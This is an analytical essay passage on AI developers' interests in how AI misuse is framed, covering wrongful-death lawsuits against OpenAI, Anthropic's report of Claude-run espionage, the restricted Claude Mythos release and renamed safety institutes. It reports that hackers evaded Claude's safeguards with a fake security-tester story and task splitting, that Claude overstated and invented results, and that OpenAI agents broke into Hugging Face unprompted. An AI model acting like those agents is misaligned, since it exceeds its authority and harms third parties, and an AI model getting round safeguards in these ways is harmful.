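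Those families argued that their claims concerned the same product, even the same version, and they expected OpenAI to use the same defences against all of them. Many similar cases make it harder to describe any one user's behaviour as extraordinary. These cases help the Raines less than they help later plaintiffs, because the question in the Raines' case is what OpenAI should have foreseen before April 2025.

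By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported the same day that the families did not yet know whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

State governments have also sued. Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general is seeking to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims at once.

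The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI has defended its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

A misuse defence is less useful against a claim of deception. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, it did so before any child broke the terms of use. The states also hold the company responsible for its models' behaviour. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in as further evidence against it, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

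The attorneys general have interests of their own. Voters elect them, and they filed about three weeks before the November elections and two months after a major settlement with Meta over similar claims. The Raines also have a stake because they are asking for damages, and their lawyers chose which chats to quote.

### The interest in blaming users

OpenAI has a clear financial interest in the misuse defence it has raised in *Raine*, whereas critics who accuse AI companies of blaming their users often have to guess at what the companies gain. If a jury decided that Adam's misuse was the only cause of his death, OpenAI would owe his parents nothing, and if it decided that he was partly at fault, OpenAI would owe them less. The Raines also want the court to order new safeguards, so the defence could spare OpenAI from changing its product.

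The plea is much weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believes. Defence lawyers usually plead every argument that might work, because a defendant that leaves one out may lose the right to use it later. The phrases "to the extent that" and "and/or" are typical of such lists. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have included misuse whether the transcripts strongly supported it or barely did, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about what happened from its inclusion in the answer.

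For the same reason, OpenAI's interest doesn't make the defence false. The transcripts may show that Adam deliberately bypassed the safeguards and that ChatGPT kept urging him to find help, or they may show what his parents describe. A court is better placed than the public to find out, since each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

*Raine* also isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe from misuse is. That depends on what models can do, how many people want to cause mass harm and what else they would need. Adam wasn't trying to harm anyone else, and OpenAI claims that he broke its rules. Someone who cites the case as proof that companies exaggerate the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons is using "misuse" in two senses.

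OpenAI's legal interest may even discourage that kind of exaggeration. A developer that keeps predicting that terrorists will use its models to make weapons is creating evidence that it foresaw the danger. If an attack happened, the victims' lawyers would use those predictions against it. The developer could answer that it had warned people and taken precautions, and the warnings might still have brought it investors or influence in the meantime. But calling a misuse unforeseeable is safer in court than having predicted it. *Raine* is therefore better evidence that developers gain from blaming users after a harm than that they gain from warning about misuse beforehand.

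Developers do not always gain most from blaming users. OpenAI could blame its models after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic could blame a foreign government when it reported Chinese cyber-espionage in November 2025.

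## Anthropic's report of Chinese cyber-espionage, November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had detected the operation in mid-September. The hackers had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers had succeeded in "a handful" of cases.

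Spies had used AI before, but Anthropic estimated that this time Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. Its operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

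Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It admitted that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind the attack, but didn't explain why in its report. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

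The next day Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The corrected figure was thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic argued that even this pace proved Claude was working autonomously. But ordinary software can also send requests faster than a person can type, so the pace shows that the hackers had automated the process but not how many decisions they left to Claude. Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90 percent partly on the same evidence, and published no data that outsiders could use to recalculate it.

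### LeCun's charge and the researchers' complaint

After the announcement, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. As The Stack reported, LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare everyone so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a month earlier.

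The espionage report would have been an odd way to argue against open-weight models. Anthropic didn't mention them in it or ask for any new law, and the hackers had misused a closed model with safeguards. Someone who wanted to restrict open-weight models could still cite the case, because Anthropic was able to ban the hackers' accounts, and a developer can't do that to people who run its published model on their own computers. LeCun's reply to Murphy didn't identify any flaw in the report. In an earlier thread, reported by Futurism, he had accused Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He would probably have made the accusation whatever the new report contained, so it is weak evidence about the report.

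Security researchers complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish these traces, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can search for them on their own networks. One consultant, who posts as Kostas T, described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, known as djnn, pointed out that outsiders could verify little of the report, and that it didn't help security teams recognise an AI agent on their networks. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

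The security firm Volexity had been more open than Anthropic a month earlier, when it reported that suspected Chinese hackers were using language models. It published indicators and explained its reasoning, which relied partly on nonsensical decisions by the hackers' software.

The researchers' complaint holds whatever Anthropic's motives were, because security teams had nothing to search for without the indicators. Anyone can confirm that the indicators are missing by reading the report, whereas LeCun's charge depends on what Anthropic's leaders intended. Publishing the indicators would have satisfied the researchers but not answered LeCun, since a company can also use a well-documented attack for lobbying.

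Some researchers concluded that the attack didn't happen as Anthropic described, although the missing indicators can't show that. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. His doubt was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so models can now do the kind of work that Anthropic described. That makes the 2025 account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

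### The evidence against China

A month later, at a congressional hearing on 17 December, Anthropic gave its reasons for blaming China. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, cited technical evidence from the network the hackers used to disguise their access to Claude, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham added that the targets matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party, and that the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese national holidays. Anthropic had also shared technical indicators with partners, including other leading AI developers.

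Graham's explanation was a real improvement on "high confidence", but outsiders could check little of it. The network evidence is probably the most informative part, and Graham didn't describe that in detail. Hackers can imitate a working day, and several other countries share China's time zone. Many spies and criminals would also want to break into large technology companies.

AI may make such accusations harder to check in future. Investigators often identify hackers by their characteristic techniques, and *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that the techniques of groups that delegate hacking to AI agents may start to look alike. Graham's evidence doesn't rely on techniques, so this doesn't directly undermine it, but other investigators would have fewer clues to confirm it with.

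Politicians mostly accepted Anthropic's account, and some misstated it. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) announced the hearing, it described an attack "against the U.S. company", although the hackers had used Anthropic's product to attack other organisations. Representative Josh Brecheen said there had been "little to no human interaction", which leaves out the people who approved each stage. Senators Hassan and Ernst were more careful and attributed to Anthropic the claim that the attack was the first of its kind. By June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) had cited Anthropic's report in stating that the case had "settled a question".

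### What each side stood to gain

Naming a foreign government made the failure of Claude's safeguards less embarrassing for Anthropic. Readers would think worse of the company if a teenager had done the same. Anthropic called the operation highly sophisticated and the group well-resourced. But the hackers had fooled Claude with a cover story, and apart from the software they wrote to coordinate the attack, they relied overwhelmingly on tools that anyone can download.

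Naming China also helped Anthropic's lobbying. On 2 December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, cited the case in a written statement to a Senate subcommittee as evidence that the dangers of competition with China were no longer speculative. The statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), urged Congress to keep strict export controls on AI chips and to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to the most advanced American models.

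The attack is poor support for either policy. The hackers used an American model running on American computers, so chip controls would not have stopped them. Anthropic already banned users in China, but the hackers got around the ban through a disguised network. Chhabra's and Graham's better argument for chip controls concerns the models China might build for itself, and it does not depend on this attack.

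Anthropic would gain commercially from chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. In September 2025, it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and presumably lost customers as a result. That sacrifice suggests that its worry about China is sincere, but Anthropic would also gain from a law extending the restriction to every American developer, because rivals could no longer pick up those customers.

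LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had published open-weight models and rules against them would hurt the company. But his salary doesn't explain his views well. NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* records that he had argued before the Senate's intelligence committee for open-source code and trained models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* says he was reportedly about to leave Meta when he made the accusation. Some of the security researchers sell services that compete with AI tools, but that doesn't affect whether the indicators were missing.

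### How far the admission counts against interest

Anthropic admitted that hackers had used Claude to break into several organisations, and that the company had taken up to two weeks to notice. A victim could quote this in a lawsuit, and customers might wonder what else the safeguards had missed. Anthropic could also have kept quiet more easily than OpenAI could after the Hugging Face break-in, because no outsider had publicly described the attack first. The admission is therefore good evidence that somebody misused Claude in roughly this way.

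Anthropic's willingness to publish an embarrassing story is evidence that Claude was misused, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the report, because only some of the company's statements were against its interest. Saying that Claude did the work of a team of hackers made the product sound powerful, and blaming China gave the company a formidable opponent. A company that wanted to exaggerate could add both claims to a true and embarrassing story. But Anthropic also volunteered that Claude invented results and that most of the attacks failed. An advertiser would have left those details out, so they count against the theory that the whole report was marketing.

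Anthropic also used the admission to promote Claude. In the report, it justifies developing models that hackers can misuse by arguing that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It advises security teams to try AI and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively. At the hearing, Graham said the hackers had probably chosen Claude for its advanced coding abilities, a plausible explanation that also reflects well on the product.

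Anthropic suffered little political damage. Congress called it to testify, but also called Google and a company that sells protection against quantum computers. The chairman treated all the witnesses as experts whose help he wanted.

### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

LeCun's prediction came closer to being tested the following summer, when a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that developers of closed models stood to benefit from the scrutiny.

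Two days later a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories conceded that nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect.

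The letter's signatories had as much at stake as Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models, and many of the others build products on those models or rent out computers to run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI later joined. OpenAI could sign without contradicting its warnings, since the letter acknowledged the risks, but its signature shows that companies had to give up little to support the letter. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

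Critics including Sacks said that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement Anthropic published, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal.

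The statement is evidence against LeCun's charge, because Amodei opposed a ban that officials were considering and that would have helped his company. The evidence isn't strong, because by then much of the industry had taken the same side and Anthropic was under pressure to explain itself.

Amodei's denial is also narrower than LeCun's accusation, because rules can push open-weight models out of the market without banning them. Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's output). He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers can't easily add safeguards or monitor use. If the tests accounted for that, a regulator might block an open-weight model and approve an equally capable closed one. The version of the tests he praised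 exempts less capable models, which would protect startups and universities but not the strongest open-weight competitors to Claude.

Such a rule could still be justified. Amodei gives the example of biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories' argument that openness helps defenders is more convincing for software, which companies can sometimes repair in days. A model may therefore help attackers more than defenders in some subjects but not in others, and testing would help to show which.

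### Later evidence about the attack

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much fuller report on hackers who had used Claude. It included indicators of compromise, which the 2025 report had lacked, and security experts largely applauded it, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). One case involved a group linked to Russian intelligence that had compromised hotel Wi-Fi systems. Microsoft had already published its own investigation of that activity, so readers could compare two accounts, which they could not do in 2025.

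Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists Russian spies, French-speaking criminals and a lone activist among the culprits, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic blames China whenever it can. But CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that Anthropic also accused Chinese AI companies of trying to copy Claude's abilities, so Anthropic still had a commercial grievance against China.

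Anthropic wrote that the method it had described in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had likewise described attackers using AI on an industrial scale. These reports support Anthropic's warning that such attacks would become common, but they don't help identify who was behind the first one. If anything, they weaken one reason for suspecting a government, because Anthropic now says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is attacking.

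Anthropic's 2026 report calls the earlier operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which sounds less certain than "high confidence". The change may just be loose wording, since Anthropic hasn't withdrawn its accusation. No victim, government or partner company appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted China's role, even though some of them received Anthropic's evidence in 2025.

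## The restricted release of Claude Mythos, April 2026

Five months after reporting the espionage campaign, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it would not sell to the public because it feared what attackers might do with it. The model had turned out to be unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned of severe consequences for economies and public safety if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users.

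Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

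Anthropic worried most about the model's skill at writing exploits, which are methods of using a flaw to attack a system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call this skill one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's previous best model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. They also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

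### The charge of fear-based marketing

About two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Critics of restricted releases often cite GPT-2, a text generator that Altman's company, OpenAI, announced in February 2019. OpenAI released it in stages, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and many people have since treated the episode as a false alarm.

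Altman's charge of hype concerned a warning about misuse rather than misalignment, since Mythos Preview attacked software when a user told it to. Calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very good, which may make companies left off the access list want it more. The blame-shifting charge doesn't fit this case well, because Anthropic restricted its own product before anyone had done harm with it.

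That April, the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* featured several critics, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Emily Bender. Bender saw a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also repeated her 2023 complaint that talk of dangerous machines distracts from what companies do.

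Bender's complaint about distraction applies poorly to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was warning about security holes in software that banks and hospitals already use, and criminals were attacking hospitals long before the model existed. Her complaint that the claims are unsubstantiated is more useful, because other people can test what a model does.

Some outsiders sided with Anthropic at once. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him, and accepted that the industry might need time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). At that point he had little to go on except Anthropic's own account.

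### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was the first substantial independent check. The Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has no model to sell, but it relies on developers for early access to theirs.

The Institute began with short exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute then tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,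 compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. It had no active defenders, lacked some common security software, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute had also given the model access to the network at the start. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system.

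These results support Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out long attacks with more skill and independence than any earlier model. They do not test the company's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software, because the Institute had built a route for attackers into the simulated network. They also do not test the prediction of severe harm to economies and public safety, which depends on how well real organisations defend themselves and how many attackers would get the model.

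In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company attack in 3 of 10. The improvement weakens the claim that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the weaker version was an early one, and that Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version in April. The first published scores therefore understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic was warning about.

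The AI Security Institute has since tried to make its simulations more realistic. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

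This test had limits too. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also doesn't show what Mythos Preview could have done in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released after Mythos Preview, failed every attempt. But the results support Anthropic's prediction that other developers would soon have models with dangerous hacking skills. The break-in at Hugging Face, a real company with real defences, supports it too.

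### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had a good reason for not publishing most of its evidence. When it announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial solution, Anthropic posted cryptographic hashes for some of the unpublished flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code that is computed from a document and changes if the document does. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the document is the one Anthropic held in April. A match would show that Anthropic didn't invent the claim later, but readers would still have to judge how serious the flaw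 was.

Anthropic also hired security experts to check 198 of the model's reports by hand. They gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. Anthropic's estimate that the model had found thousands of serious flaws depends on the unchecked reports being about as accurate. Those reports may be less accurate, because Anthropic's policy was to send the flaws that looked most severe for human review.

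Carlini and colleagues admitted that one of their showcase discoveries, a 16-year-old flaw in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was not critical and would be hard to exploit. They also reported that the model found a flaw in software that separates customers' programs on shared computers, but could not turn it into a working exploit. These admissions, like the failures Anthropic volunteered in the espionage report, count against the marketing theory.

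In June the research group Epoch AI compared Anthropic's claims with all the public evidence it could find, and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them. For exploits, it combined about 15 sets of tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The plausible range for Mythos Preview is 3 to 13 months, and even the low end is a real advance.

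Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

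The least impressive result came from curl, a data-transfer program that experts and earlier AI tools had already searched thoroughly for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Curl was a particularly hard test because the easy flaws were gone, but the result suggests that the earlier tools were already good.

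The security company XBOW was more impressed. The Decoder reported that XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 and called the model "a major advance". XBOW also saw limits to the model, and it wasn't a complete outsider, since Anthropic had given it access.

The accusation of hype is therefore somewhat plausible for Anthropic's claims about discovering flaws, since much of the increase may have come from spending, but it is weak for its claims about exploits. Exploits were a main reason Anthropic withheld the model, so its decision relied on the claims with the best independent support.

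### OpenAI restricts its own model

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement and a week before Altman's accusation, OpenAI also restricted access to a model. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model, trained to refuse fewer requests about security. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it.

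Altman could still be right about Anthropic's marketing, and OpenAI withheld less than Anthropic did. OpenAI kept the ordinary GPT-5.4 on public sale and held back only a version with fewer restrictions, while Anthropic held back a whole model. OpenAI also planned to expand its access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could prove they were defenders. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI stood to gain from that argument, because every security team Anthropic left out was a possible customer.

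OpenAI had started its access programme in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was already worried about misuse or at least preparing for it. That weakens the suggestion that OpenAI was copying a successful publicity campaign. It also supports the general view that some hacking abilities need controls, though not necessarily controls as strict as Anthropic's.

Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had estimated another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 seemed to have come close within weeks. In the British Institute's comparison, it scored 71.4 percent on expert exercises and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Willison (2026), who had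 supported Anthropic's restriction, noted that the comparable OpenAI model was already generally available.

Epoch AI's later figures partly support Anthropic's estimate. They put the stronger version of Mythos Preview four or five months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5, a smaller lead than Anthropic expected. Overestimating the lead made Anthropic look good, which fits the marketing theory, but it could also have been an honest mistake by a company that didn't know what its rivals had in development.

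The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. Sceptics also noted that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. But the British researchers needed only six hours to develop a technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and the Institute could not confirm that the final version worked. A few weeks without an obvious disaster is weak evidence of safety, since successful spies try to stay hidden.

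OpenAI kept its most permissive models restricted. On 7 May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) that the new version was mainly more willing to help with security tasks and was not meant to be much more capable than the public model. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber's abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*).

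### Real danger or a sales technique

The tests make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger. They can't show that danger was its only reason for restricting the model, because a company with a dangerous product can also benefit from the publicity. To learn about the motive, outsiders would need to look at what Anthropic gave up by restricting the model and why it later relaxed the restriction.

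Withholding its best model from public sale was a large sacrifice only if Anthropic had the computing power to serve the public. In that case, it gave up sales that it would have been slow to give up for a model it thought ordinary. But The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power. If so, it gave up very little, and a safety warning was a more attractive explanation than a shortage of chips. Anthropic's records of its spare computing capacity in April could test this. The $100 million in free use is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a cash payment of that size would be, because Anthropic valued it at its own prices and it introduced the model to large companies that could pay later.

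Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, although by then a competitor was winning customers with a similar product. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, and in June the government used export controls against the company's most powerful models. Because the choice was not entirely Anthropic's own, its continued restraint after that was only weak evidence of good motives.

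In October Anthropic let security professionals in general apply for its most capable models, with three levels of access. This was close to the system OpenAI had favoured in April. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to widen access once it had better safeguards, so the change is consistent with its stated reason, but it may also have wanted more customers once the publicity had faded. Independent tests of the safeguards in April and October would help to separate these explanations. If the safeguards had become much harder to defeat, Anthropic would have had a safety reason to widen access. Otherwise, commercial pressure would be the likelier cause.

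Comparing Mythos Preview with older models on the same unexamined software and with the same budget would show whether Anthropic had exaggerated its skill at finding flaws. But the company could have believed its exaggerated claims. The best evidence of its motive would be internal messages from before 7 April, especially any that discussed releasing the model more widely and gave reasons for deciding against it.

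## Governments and the focus on hostile users of AI

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it feared that criminals and foreign spies would misuse the model. Governments share this fear and have based much of their AI policy on it. Critics think this emphasis suits governments because their armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI, and warning about terrorists lets officials avoid questions about that use.

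### Weapons policy and military AI

Khlaaf and colleagues argued in *Mind the Gap* that official concern with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of military AI. They were writing about commercial foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

Their argument begins with the rules that came from the fear of weapons. Officials assumed that models trained with more computing power would gain dangerous new abilities, so they relied on computing thresholds and considered limits on publishing models' parameters. The American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, but made no similar exception for models trained on personal data.

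Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that these measures would stop even someone trying to build a weapon. Developers have matched the abilities of large models with much less computing power, and attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying a model through its public interface. Their point about parameters is weaker, since one of the studies they cite recovered only some of a commercial model's parameters.

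Meanwhile, companies were offering the same kind of model to armed forces, and rules about pathogens don't affect such sales. Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to the American military as a battlefield tool. The defence contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public information.

AI companies train their models on personal data scraped from the web or bought from brokers. An army, or a foreign enemy with access to the model, can use the same data to find and watch the people it describes. Khlaaf and colleagues know of no method that reliably prevents this. They add that adopting commercial models makes armed forces easier to attack, because an enemy could plant false or malicious material in the web pages that developers use for training. They recommend considering military models built separately from commercial ones.

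Khlaaf and colleagues take their evidence of deaths from Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel's armed forces used to select targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not foundation models. For foundation models, they rely largely on sales pitches, proposals and simulations, so in 2024 their warning was partly a forecast, like the weapons warnings they criticised.

They also don't measure whether one subject crowded out the other, which would require something like a count of hearings, bills or research grants over time. They show that the rules had a gap, but legislators might have neglected military AI even if nobody had mentioned bioweapons.

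They also do not estimate the biological risk. They call it hypothetical and its main premise unproven, but an unproven danger can still be large. Their criticism of computing thresholds may even make the danger look worse, because if small models can match large ones, a government will find it harder to keep a dangerous model away from someone who wants to make a pathogen.

### Two safety institutes get new names

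On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

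All of those examples involve hostile users. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate, but Kyle said the work wouldn't change. The clearest loss was the study of bias, which the government said the institute would not focus on, so people who worry about discrimination had more reason to object than people who worry about misalignment.

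Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The press release had discussed criminals and foreign enemies but not this possibility, so anyone who read only the release would not have learned that the government was also thinking about misalignment.

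Khlaaf was more concerned about the defence laboratory. She took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military use of advanced AI, though the government had said the partnership was meant to assess risks. She welcomed the chance that the institute would investigate those risks, but warned that superficial tests could give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. In the same press release, the government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That gave ministers a reason to hope Anthropic's models did well, but it doesn't show that the institute's scientists tested them less strictly.

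On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He was questioning the motives behind earlier safety policy, although he then gave the new centre national security work.

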